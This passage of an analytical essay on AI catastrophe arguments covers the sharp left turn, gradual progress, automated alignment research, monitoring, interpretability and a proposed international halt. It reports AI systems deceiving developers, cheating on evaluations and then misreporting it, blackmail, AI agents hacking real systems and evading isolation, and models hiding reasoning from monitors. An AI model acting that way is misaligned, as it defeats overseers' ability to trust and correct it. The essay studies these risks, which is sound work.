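Yudkowsky bases his estimate of how many problems would stay hidden on when an AI would begin deceiving its developers. If deception appears about as early as a typical problem of superintelligence, about half of the other problems will appear only after it does. Paul Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they lose anyway, and if they solve it, they can see the remaining problems and work on those. On this view, the later problems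 add much less to the danger than Yudkowsky's estimate suggests. However, researchers would still have to know that they had solved deception, and the Armstrong comparison applies to that step.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. This failure would not depend on earlier deception.

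He illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects such as physics, biotechnology and psychology. Its skill at reasoning carries over to these subjects, but its acceptance of shutdown doesn't.

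Soares thinks this would happen because there is a strong pull towards good reasoning but no similar pull towards the right goals. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which training corrects. Many different tasks also teach the same general lessons about how to reason. But a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, so better reasoning doesn't correct a bad goal.

Better reasoning could undo earlier safety training. An AI might learn to accept shutdown in its training environments and later work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any other goal. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares such training to teaching a system arithmetic and then trying to make it say that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in the training examples, but it would probably fail on very different problems.

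None of this requires an AI to rewrite itself. Humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares calls alignment a normal scientific problem of a kind people have solved before, contrary to the common belief that he considers it extraordinarily difficult. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

His main evidence for a sudden jump is human evolution. Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute over that evidence in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Quintin Pope argues that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on far more ideas than other animals could. Language models already take in huge numbers of human ideas, so he sees no reason to expect another such jump.

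Byrnes answers that progress also requires judging which ideas make sense and building on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data. An AI that could do this in every field might go far beyond human knowledge. When Byrnes wrote, public models could not do it to any significant degree.

The evidence on whether alignment would carry over is also mixed. Training Claude to give ethical advice improved its behaviour in quite different situations, which counts somewhat against Soares, but Claude had not made the kind of leap he describes. He wrote in 2022 that good scores on alignment tests before such a leap would not reassure him. He also admitted that sceptics might stay sceptical until it was too late, and called this an inconvenient property of his model.

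If good behaviour before a leap in ability can't show how an AI will behave afterwards, the claim that catastrophe is near-certain needs other evidence. The main candidate is a disputed analogy with evolution. Soares says he could change his mind if he had a technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, though he doesn't specify the levels.

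### The reply that progress is gradual

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. He argues that developers keep training AI as it becomes more capable, so they never have to apply methods from weak systems directly to much stronger ones. Before anyone builds an AI that could invent a devastating weapon, people will be able to study AIs that can do slightly less impressive things.

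He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long while it waited for a chance to take over, because training rewards impressive work and so would select against a system that held back. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, getting a little better at it each year rather than suddenly gaining the ability at a single threshold.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, estimated in a 2019 interview that AI had about a 90 percent chance of causing no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future. He expected problems to appear early and researchers to fix them, because nobody wants a misaligned AI. His optimism depended heavily on gradual progress. If he assumed a sudden jump in ability, he put the chance of doom at about 70 percent, though he was much less sure of that figure.

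Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns the hope of early correction into a strategy in which developers would use safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned system, so they wouldn't have to align it perfectly at the start. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Without them, a child bowling for the first time will almost certainly miss the pins. The strategy is for early AGI systems, which people could still correct.

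One answer from pessimists is that an AI's abilities can grow gradually while its chance to take control appears suddenly. A prisoner who gets slightly stronger every day will one day be able to force the door, and watching them before then may not reveal whether they'll leave. Under Christiano's gradual training, each new system would be about as capable as the last, but it might be the first that could win a conflict with humans.

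Progress might also stop being gradual. Bensinger and colleagues note that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that steady improvement could lead to an AI capable of independent research, followed by a jump to superintelligence, and that it would be hard to stop between the two.

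Another worry is that developers will hide the symptoms of a problem instead of fixing its cause. Shah thought this might be his main disagreement with the pessimists. The attacks by AI agents in July 2026 gave developers the kind of early warning he expected. Christiano shares some of this worry. He thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

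Experience so far partly supports the gradualists. In a discussion of *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a commenter argued that developers learn something from each generation of models without having to make a dangerous leap. The commenter conceded that the argument could fail if AI improved itself without human involvement, and wanted such self-improvement banned. Byrnes objected that the lack of a sharp left turn so far is a weak reason to expect there will never be one.

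### Avoiding a critical try

People might be able to avoid ever facing a critical try. Carlsmith defines this as the first point at which AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone. From then on, people could no longer stop the AI, so safety would depend on what it chose to do. People might not know when they had reached that point.

A single AI might never reach this point if people keep power widely distributed and keep improving their defences. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible and worth working towards. But defending against a superintelligent hacker might require other superintelligent systems, and people would then depend on those systems not to join the attack.

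Preventing AI systems from communicating secretly would help, although the agents in July 2026 found a way around their isolation. Several systems might also seek power at about the same time without agreeing to, for instance during a war that left people less able to respond. If their attempts were months apart, people would have more time to contain each one. Carlsmith thinks some group of AI systems will probably become able to take over by working together if development continues unabated.

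Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, he expects superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out. Carlsmith's proposals could still delay the critical try, giving people more time to learn from systems that couldn't yet take over.

### An example with ten generations

Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance that humanity survives all ten is

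0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

Now suppose that each generation teaches developers enough to halve the risk from the next. The risks are 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, and the chance of survival is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 90 percent

More generations would hardly change this result, because the risks shrink so quickly. The next table adds two cases in which the lessons work for nine generations and then fail at the tenth, the first system that could defeat humanity on its own.

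| What developers learn | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the risk stays at 5% | 60% |
| Enough to halve the risk every time | 90% |
| The same until the tenth generation, which has a 50% risk | 45% |
| The same until the tenth generation, which has a 95% risk | 5% |

Nine successes hardly matter in the last case, which is the one that worries Yudkowsky. Optimists expect something closer to the second case because they think the tenth system will resemble the ninth. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence for either side, but they show how much the pessimistic conclusion depends on the last step.

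Someone who gave equal chances to the second and fourth cases would estimate a 47 percent chance of survival. Doubt about whether the lessons will carry over can therefore justify great alarm, but near-certainty of catastrophe requires confidence that they will almost completely fail to carry over.

### How quickly AI is speeding up AI research

If AI moved quickly from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence (a "fast takeoff"), there would be less time to learn from each system before the next arrived. Takeoff could be very fast if AI improved AI research and that research produced better AI, in a feedback loop. People call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

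The loop requires AI that can choose good experiments as well as write code. Experiments use scarce computing power, so a researcher who chooses them well gets more from the same machines. *TastyBench* calls this skill "research taste" and divides it into strategic taste, which it compares to picking a mountain, and tactical taste, which it compares to choosing how to climb it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to the second kind. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fitting models to human preferences, which were kept secret so that models couldn't have seen the answers. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

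They compared 20 models with 24 human experts, who had the same computing budget and the same AI programmer. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They measured efficiency as

efficiency = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

for the same score. A model that took 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 would have an efficiency of 2.

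Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average efficiency of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, which is good evidence that Opus beat the human standard, though the margin is uncertain. Its attempts cost about $282 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts'. These results are some evidence that AI has the judgement Byrnes thought it needed, at least in one field.

From 2023 to December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in a year. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress often slows late in a project, so a slightly better researcher may match an expert's final result much sooner without going far beyond it.

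Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI classifier to look for new ideas in 540 of the models' chosen solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from their best runs. It found no components that were new to the research literature. The models mostly made progress by combining and adapting known methods. The human experts' solutions had no new components either, so the result may reflect the tasks more than a limit on AI.

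Real AI research is also messier than these tasks, because it often involves many chips and researchers may have no quick, reliable score to tell them whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the two models' efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks were too few to establish the size of the drop. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

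TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of which problems to study. That would be harder to score, because experts often disagree. When Anthropic built a test of judgement about AI safety proposals, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time.

If the recent trend continued and also applied to the rest of research taste, an intelligence explosion would be considerably more likely. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies AI timelines. The chance that better research taste alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the middle estimate for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

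The results of a second calculation, an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, depend heavily on its assumptions. When the model left out research taste, AI progress was not quite self-sustaining. Adding the TasteVal trend made it self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, provided that AI ran all the experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress could be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also took more than about 30 percent of spending, it could not be self-sustaining at all.

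TasteVal is evidence that one part of the feedback loop is strengthening quickly, but not that an intelligence explosion has begun. It also gives some support to both sides of the dispute about learning from failures. The pace changed sharply in December 2025, but the models then improved fairly steadily, without one enormous leap. Developers could still study each model before building the next, but they would have to work fast, because on the recent trend AI becomes about 60 percent more efficient at choosing experiments every two months.

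## Whether AI systems can help align stronger ones

If AI can speed up AI research, it can also speed up alignment research. Most researchers who think alignment is tractable are counting on this. They want to align a system of roughly human ability, have it work out how to align a more capable one, and then repeat the process, so that people don't have to work out unaided how to align a superintelligence.

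1. Developers train a system that is about as good at alignment research as an experienced human, and align it well enough to trust its work. Present methods have to hold up to that level of ability, but no further.
2. They run thousands of copies of it. This takes a lot of computing power, and research problems that many workers can tackle at once.
3. People check the results, with help from other AI systems. They must be able to tell sound work from work that only looks sound.
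4. They use the results to align a somewhat stronger system, which takes over the research. Each round has to teach them enough to handle the next increase in ability, and they need time to learn it.

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligence, mainly by building a trustworthy AI researcher that would solve the rest. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and Leike has continued to pursue the idea at Anthropic. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, says that every AI company's alignment plan now depends on this approach.

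AI already does much of the labour in AI research. Inc. Russia cites company figures in its report on a letter that AISI sent to the British prime minister in November 2026. Under human supervision, Claude did most of the work in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The average OpenAI researcher now oversees almost six working days' worth of AI agents' work each day. These figures cover AI research of all kinds, so they don't show that alignment is keeping pace with ability.

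### Why checking may be easier than inventing

In research, an answer is often easier to check than to find. Similarly, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check 89 × 97 in a few seconds. Christiano, in his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, wrote that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. Yudkowsky had argued that the most important case is an exception, because no AI output would be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it.

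In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike replies that developers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They can read and understand such a model's work because it is in their own field. He also argues that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher could too.

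That last step fails if, as Yampolskiy believes, no method exists. It is also weaker if alignment resembles P versus NP, where a great deal of extra labour might not produce the missing idea.

Researchers can partly test whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. They train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and measure the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

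Suppose a weak model scores 60 percent, and a strong model scores 90 percent after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 81 percent when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has outperformed the weak model and recovered 70 percent of the gap between 60 and 90. But researchers need the correct answers to get the 90 percent figure, and nobody will have those for problems that only a superintelligence can solve.

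### The evidence for optimism

Leike was worried in early 2025. Companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or often lied. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. He wrote an internal memo about these problems, which he now says "didn't age well".

He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In each audit, one AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A second AI then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

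There is some evidence that the models have not just learned to recognise audits. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The model then thought about being tested much less often, and its behaviour improved. If it had been behaving well only for the auditors, one would expect its behaviour to get worse.

Misalignment scores have continued to improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, gives scores that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, discussed. They fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of the four models compared. Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of tests makes these scores harder to interpret. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes alignment improving as models become more capable,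 but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 exposed a weakness in this evidence. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier reports on its models. So the auditors had seen the right kinds of fault but underestimated how severe they could become. A falling average score suggests that ordinary behaviour is improving, but it is little guide to the worst thing a model might do.

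The evidence about research skill is stronger. Leike reports that Claude writes almost all of his team's research code, reads most of the transcripts and can pass the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* directly compared AI agents with human researchers. The agents worked on ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the results on safety benchmarks to improve the method. The 28 human researchers, all experienced, had up to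 eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

The best AI methods beat the human ones. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. So the plan worked on a small scale, including a modest step up in model size. But Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, and the hardest problems in alignment have no such benchmark.

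### Why Hubinger expects it to get harder

Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, also thinks the plan is very good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he writes that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection over those of an average human.

Hubinger thinks developers have done well so far because they can still check directly what the models do. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning and did melodramatic things like blackmail, which he thinks they picked up from fiction about AI.

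He argues that this may change. A language model can play many characters, including one based on its own guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Training selects against this character in a weak model, which plays it badly, but would favour it if a stronger model could play it well. If the character were misaligned, it could hide this much better than the villains of science fiction do.

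His greatest worry is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. A system that has to make money over several years does better if it gathers resources and influence and avoids being shut down, so training would reward the behavior that pessimists fear. Enough of this training might produce a system with long-term goals, which would have a reason to look aligned during training. When he wrote, companies had done very little training of this kind. He had become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself create a misaligned agent.

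Hubinger therefore wants people to keep working on the hard problems. Automation will be gradual, so humans will probably still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive. Making the AI researcher trustworthy may require solving some of them first, which would make the plan partly circular. People who have never worked on a problem are also poor judges of someone else's solution. And companies in a race may not have time to solve the problems if they leave them all until the end.

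### How big is each step?

A reader of Hubinger's essay thought he was too pessimistic and compared the plan to proof by induction. The reader argued that today's models are well aligned and that each model can help align the next, which is only slightly more capable. The reader cited experiments in which people with little expertise, helped by an AI, successfully supervised a stronger model. In the reader's view, no single model would be able to take over the world, so people could keep learning from their mistakes.

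Hubinger agreed that one new model was unlikely to gain that much power. But a misaligned model would not need to, because companies will use it to design its successor. If it could make the successor pursue its goals, later models could gain the power instead. The induction, in which each model aligns the next, would then preserve the wrong values just as well as the right ones.

He added that AI improves exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another reader asked what units he was using. Suppose the longest task a model can do doubles with each generation, from one hour to two, four and eight. The gap grows if one counts hours and stays the same if one counts doublings. Chess ratings, which measure ability by who beats whom, behave like doublings. A player rated d points higher has an expected score of

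1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of 64 percent, whether the players are beginners or champions. The reader pointed out that AI has been improving at a roughly constant rate on ratings of this kind.

Hubinger still found the task-length figures more relevant, and noted that AI companies' revenue is also growing exponentially. The plan depends on how much harder it gets to check each model's work, and none of these numbers measures that. He did report from experience that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

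### Dickens and the steam engine

Hubinger is confident that developers would succeed if alignment only meant training away visible faults, a task around the "steam engine" mark on Olah's scale. Dickens disagrees. He points out that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. Earlier steam machines had stayed in one place and needed no brakes. Cugnot built his vehicle without them and allegedly drove it into a wall.

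Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake will be fatal. The problem is easy by engineering standards, but people solved it by learning from crashes. Similarly, a company might align an almost dangerous model, move on to superintelligence, and find that its methods failed for a reason that a little tinkering would have fixed, but too late to try again. Or the company might know exactly what to do and skip it because a competitor was close behind.

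He objects to using AI for alignment on three grounds: nobody knows how hard the problem is, nobody has tried the method before, and everyone dies if it fails. Assuming that alignment is easy answers only the first objection.

This story assumes that the crash is fatal, which holds only if the first failure would be final. The point about haste is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. But Dickens himself puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10 percent if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. That would be a terrible risk to take, but it is far below the near-certainty that the shipwreck view claims.

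### Work that only looks right

Pessimists think the plan is most likely to fail at the third step. A method for aligning superintelligence may have no decisive test until somebody uses it on a superintelligence, so until then people have to rely on judgement. An AI doing this research might make an honest mistake that nobody notices or, if it is untrustworthy, produce work that merely satisfies its reviewers. Training it on reviewers' approval would reward such work.

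A reader of Leike's essay argued that more reviewers might not help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while human science corrects itself through different groups that make different mistakes and criticise one another. The reader added that judgement comes into every part of research, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

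Suppose an AI proposes 100 alignment methods, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer approves all the sound ones and rejects 90 percent of the rest. Nine of the 19 approved methods, nearly half, would be unsound. Requiring approval from three such reviewers would reduce the nine to an average of 0.09 if their errors were independent, but would not reduce it at all if they all missed the same methods.

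Recent experience gives the objection some support. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success, but made little progress. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has a similar difficulty. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that the strictest available measures of whether researchers have explained a network score every existing method at zero. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures, which make it harder to tell a real explanation from a merely plausible one. But a method that scored above zero on the strict measures would clearly be progress, whether a person or an AI system invented it.

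AI systems also give unreliable accounts of their own work. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated. When AISI asked them about it, fewer than half of their answers both described what they had done and called it wrong. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but it warned that cheating is especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. More capable models did not cheat more often, so cheating seems to depend on training, which developers can change.

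Leike suggests several ways around the problem. Researchers can separate out parts of the work that they know how to score, as Chen and colleagues did. They can have AI try a very large number of ideas, then repeat the promising experiments many times. They can also make the judgements themselves and automate the rest. If judgement takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI makes everything else instant, the research goes ten times as fast. That may still not be enough if research on making AI more capable speeds up even more.

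Researchers can also test the checkers by deliberately training a model to have a hidden fault and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Hubinger wants much more of this work because it gives researchers cases where they know the right answer. The tests produce an error rate, which is better than an argument about whether checking is easy, but that rate applies only to faults that people know how to plant.

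### Reading a model's reasoning

Checking would be much easier if people could see why a model did something. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers at several organisations, recommended monitoring this text for signs of bad intentions. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

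Hubinger doubts that written reasoning will expose a model that sabotages safety research, since the model may not need to write that part down. One of his critics answered that a model that had to keep all its sabotage out of its written reasoning could do far less damage, and that people should be very glad of this restriction.

The alternative is to look inside the network. Hubinger has high hopes for this approach because he sees no fundamental reason it should get harder as models grow. A more capable model can appear aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't obvious that it can do so without representing internally that it is being tested.

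For years, interpretability researchers hoped to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team gave up that goal for more practical work, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

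The most promising tool translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built it. They take the list of numbers h that represents what the network is doing at some moment. One language model, V, turns h into a description in words. A second model, R, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training adjusts both models to make

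R(V(h)) ≈ h

A description that omits something important gives R too little information, so the descriptions come to include more during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. AI auditors with the tool were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

This helps with the worry about work that only looks right, because the evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account of itself. However, the training rewards V for helping R and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

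In October 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire announced an estimate that about 90 percent of the signals they examined from individual units in one large language model had one main function. This was surprising because many people had thought that networks mixed unrelated concepts together almost arbitrarily. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the reaction in *I Can See Everything* and considers the work important but the excitement overdone. Researchers could know what most of a model's parts do and still be far from understanding the goals of the whole system.

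Hubinger thinks people could end up able to tell reliably that a model is misaligned but have no good way to fix it. Training the model until it passes the detector would raise the Lance Armstrong problem again.

The tools exist and have found real problems, but nobody has shown that they will work on much stronger systems. According to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI told the prime minister in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable AI. It would be equally hard to produce reliable evidence that these techniques must fail, and the claim that catastrophe is near-certain requires something close to that.

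Success also depends heavily on how long people have to check each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic now waits at least two weeks, according to the Vietnamese news report *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* in An ninh Thủ đô. In the summer of 2026, a month after Anthropic first disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems, the company was still working out why.

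## Whether development can be stopped, and what follows if it cannot

The social claim, that companies and states will build superintelligence despite the danger, could be true even if nobody wants a catastrophe. A developer might prefer that nobody built superintelligence and still build it for fear that a rival would get there first. If developers agreed to slow down or stop, people would have longer to check each model. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

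### A game with two developers

In a hypothetical game, two developers each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. The table gives the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice, if no catastrophe follows.

| Choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | −5 |
| Build | 10 | 2 |

If either of them builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −100 instead. A developer who builds alone can therefore expect

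10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

A mutual pause is worth 3, so building alone is better only if p is below 7/110, or about 6.4 percent. Below that threshold, each developer does better by building, whether or not the other does. So both build, and each gets at most 2 instead of the 3 from a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Above the threshold, a developer who trusts the rival to pause should pause too. But against a rival who builds, building is worth 2 − 102p and pausing is worth −5 − 95p. The difference is 7(1 − p), so building is the better answer unless catastrophe is certain. The problem has become one of trust. If q is a developer's confidence that the rival will pause, pausing is the better choice when

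q > 7(1 − p) / 103p

| Probability of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 95% | 0.4% |

The more dangerous superintelligence seems, the less trust a pause requires. But the developers may disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks p is 20 percent and the other 2 percent. The second expects 7.8 from building alone, so it will build even if the first pauses. The first can foresee this and builds too, because it expects −18.4 if both build and −24 if only the second does. The first would have paused with a rival that shared its estimate, so evidence that raised the second's estimate above 6.4 percent could lead both to pause.

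Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe has very little reason to join a race. If p is 99 percent, building in response to a rival gains only 0.07 points. So "somebody else will build it anyway" is a much better excuse for a developer who thinks the technology is probably safe than for one who expects catastrophe.

Even the rule that a developer should build if a rival does assumes that a second developer adds no danger. If one developer alone creates a 10 percent risk and a race between two raises it above about 16 percent, the second does better by staying out.

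Some heads of AI companies have said their support for slowing development depends on others slowing down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The next month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

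Trust matters less if each side can watch the other. Suppose a developer would notice at once if its rival began building, and would start building too. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 2 − 102p, which is less than the 3 from keeping to the pause whatever p is, so even a developer who saw no danger would keep to it. But detection takes time, and a cheat might gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

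### MIRI's proposed halt

MIRI has drafted a treaty that relies on this kind of monitoring. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

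The proposal limits the number of calculations a company may use to train an AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10²² would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many calculations. People could keep using existing models.

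Verification would work in several steps.

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Factories report new ones. This is feasible because few companies make the chips and training a leading model takes thousands of them.
2. Owners move any large group of chips into a monitored data centre. The limit outside is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
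3. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections.
4. Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to detect violations.

A hidden group of chips at the 16-chip limit would take roughly two weeks to reach the lower training limit and four years to reach the upper one, if each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A secret project to compete with today's leading models would need far more chips, which would make it easier to find.

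The research ban is harder to enforce because ideas take up no space and use no electricity. If secret research doubled the efficiency of training every year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 32 times as much computing power, or eight times what DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues admit that progress in AI could make their plan less effective. They thought the plan would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but that monitoring would get harder the longer it was delayed, because chips would spread.

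To enforce a halt against a country that refuses to join, Scher and colleagues also suggest sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disrupting the country's AI projects. This might work against a small state, but disrupting a project in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. A halt led by the two strongest powers avoids the worst version of this problem, but only while both support it.

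Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. The United States and China would control who could use large numbers of chips, and their inspectors would have access to sensitive information. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. They also accept that it would cost industry money and that people would lose some benefits of more advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A halt lasting decades could lead to many such deaths, and this loss is part of the reason a mutual pause is worth only 3 in the game.

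One can support the treaty without holding the shipwreck view. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough to justify it, since people take strict precautions against much smaller risks. Their proposal is technically detailed, but they wrote that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

### Calls for a halt in 2026

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closer to MIRI's position than any other American legislators, with a bill they announced on September 3, after AI agents had broken into the systems of several companies that summer. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements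 to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

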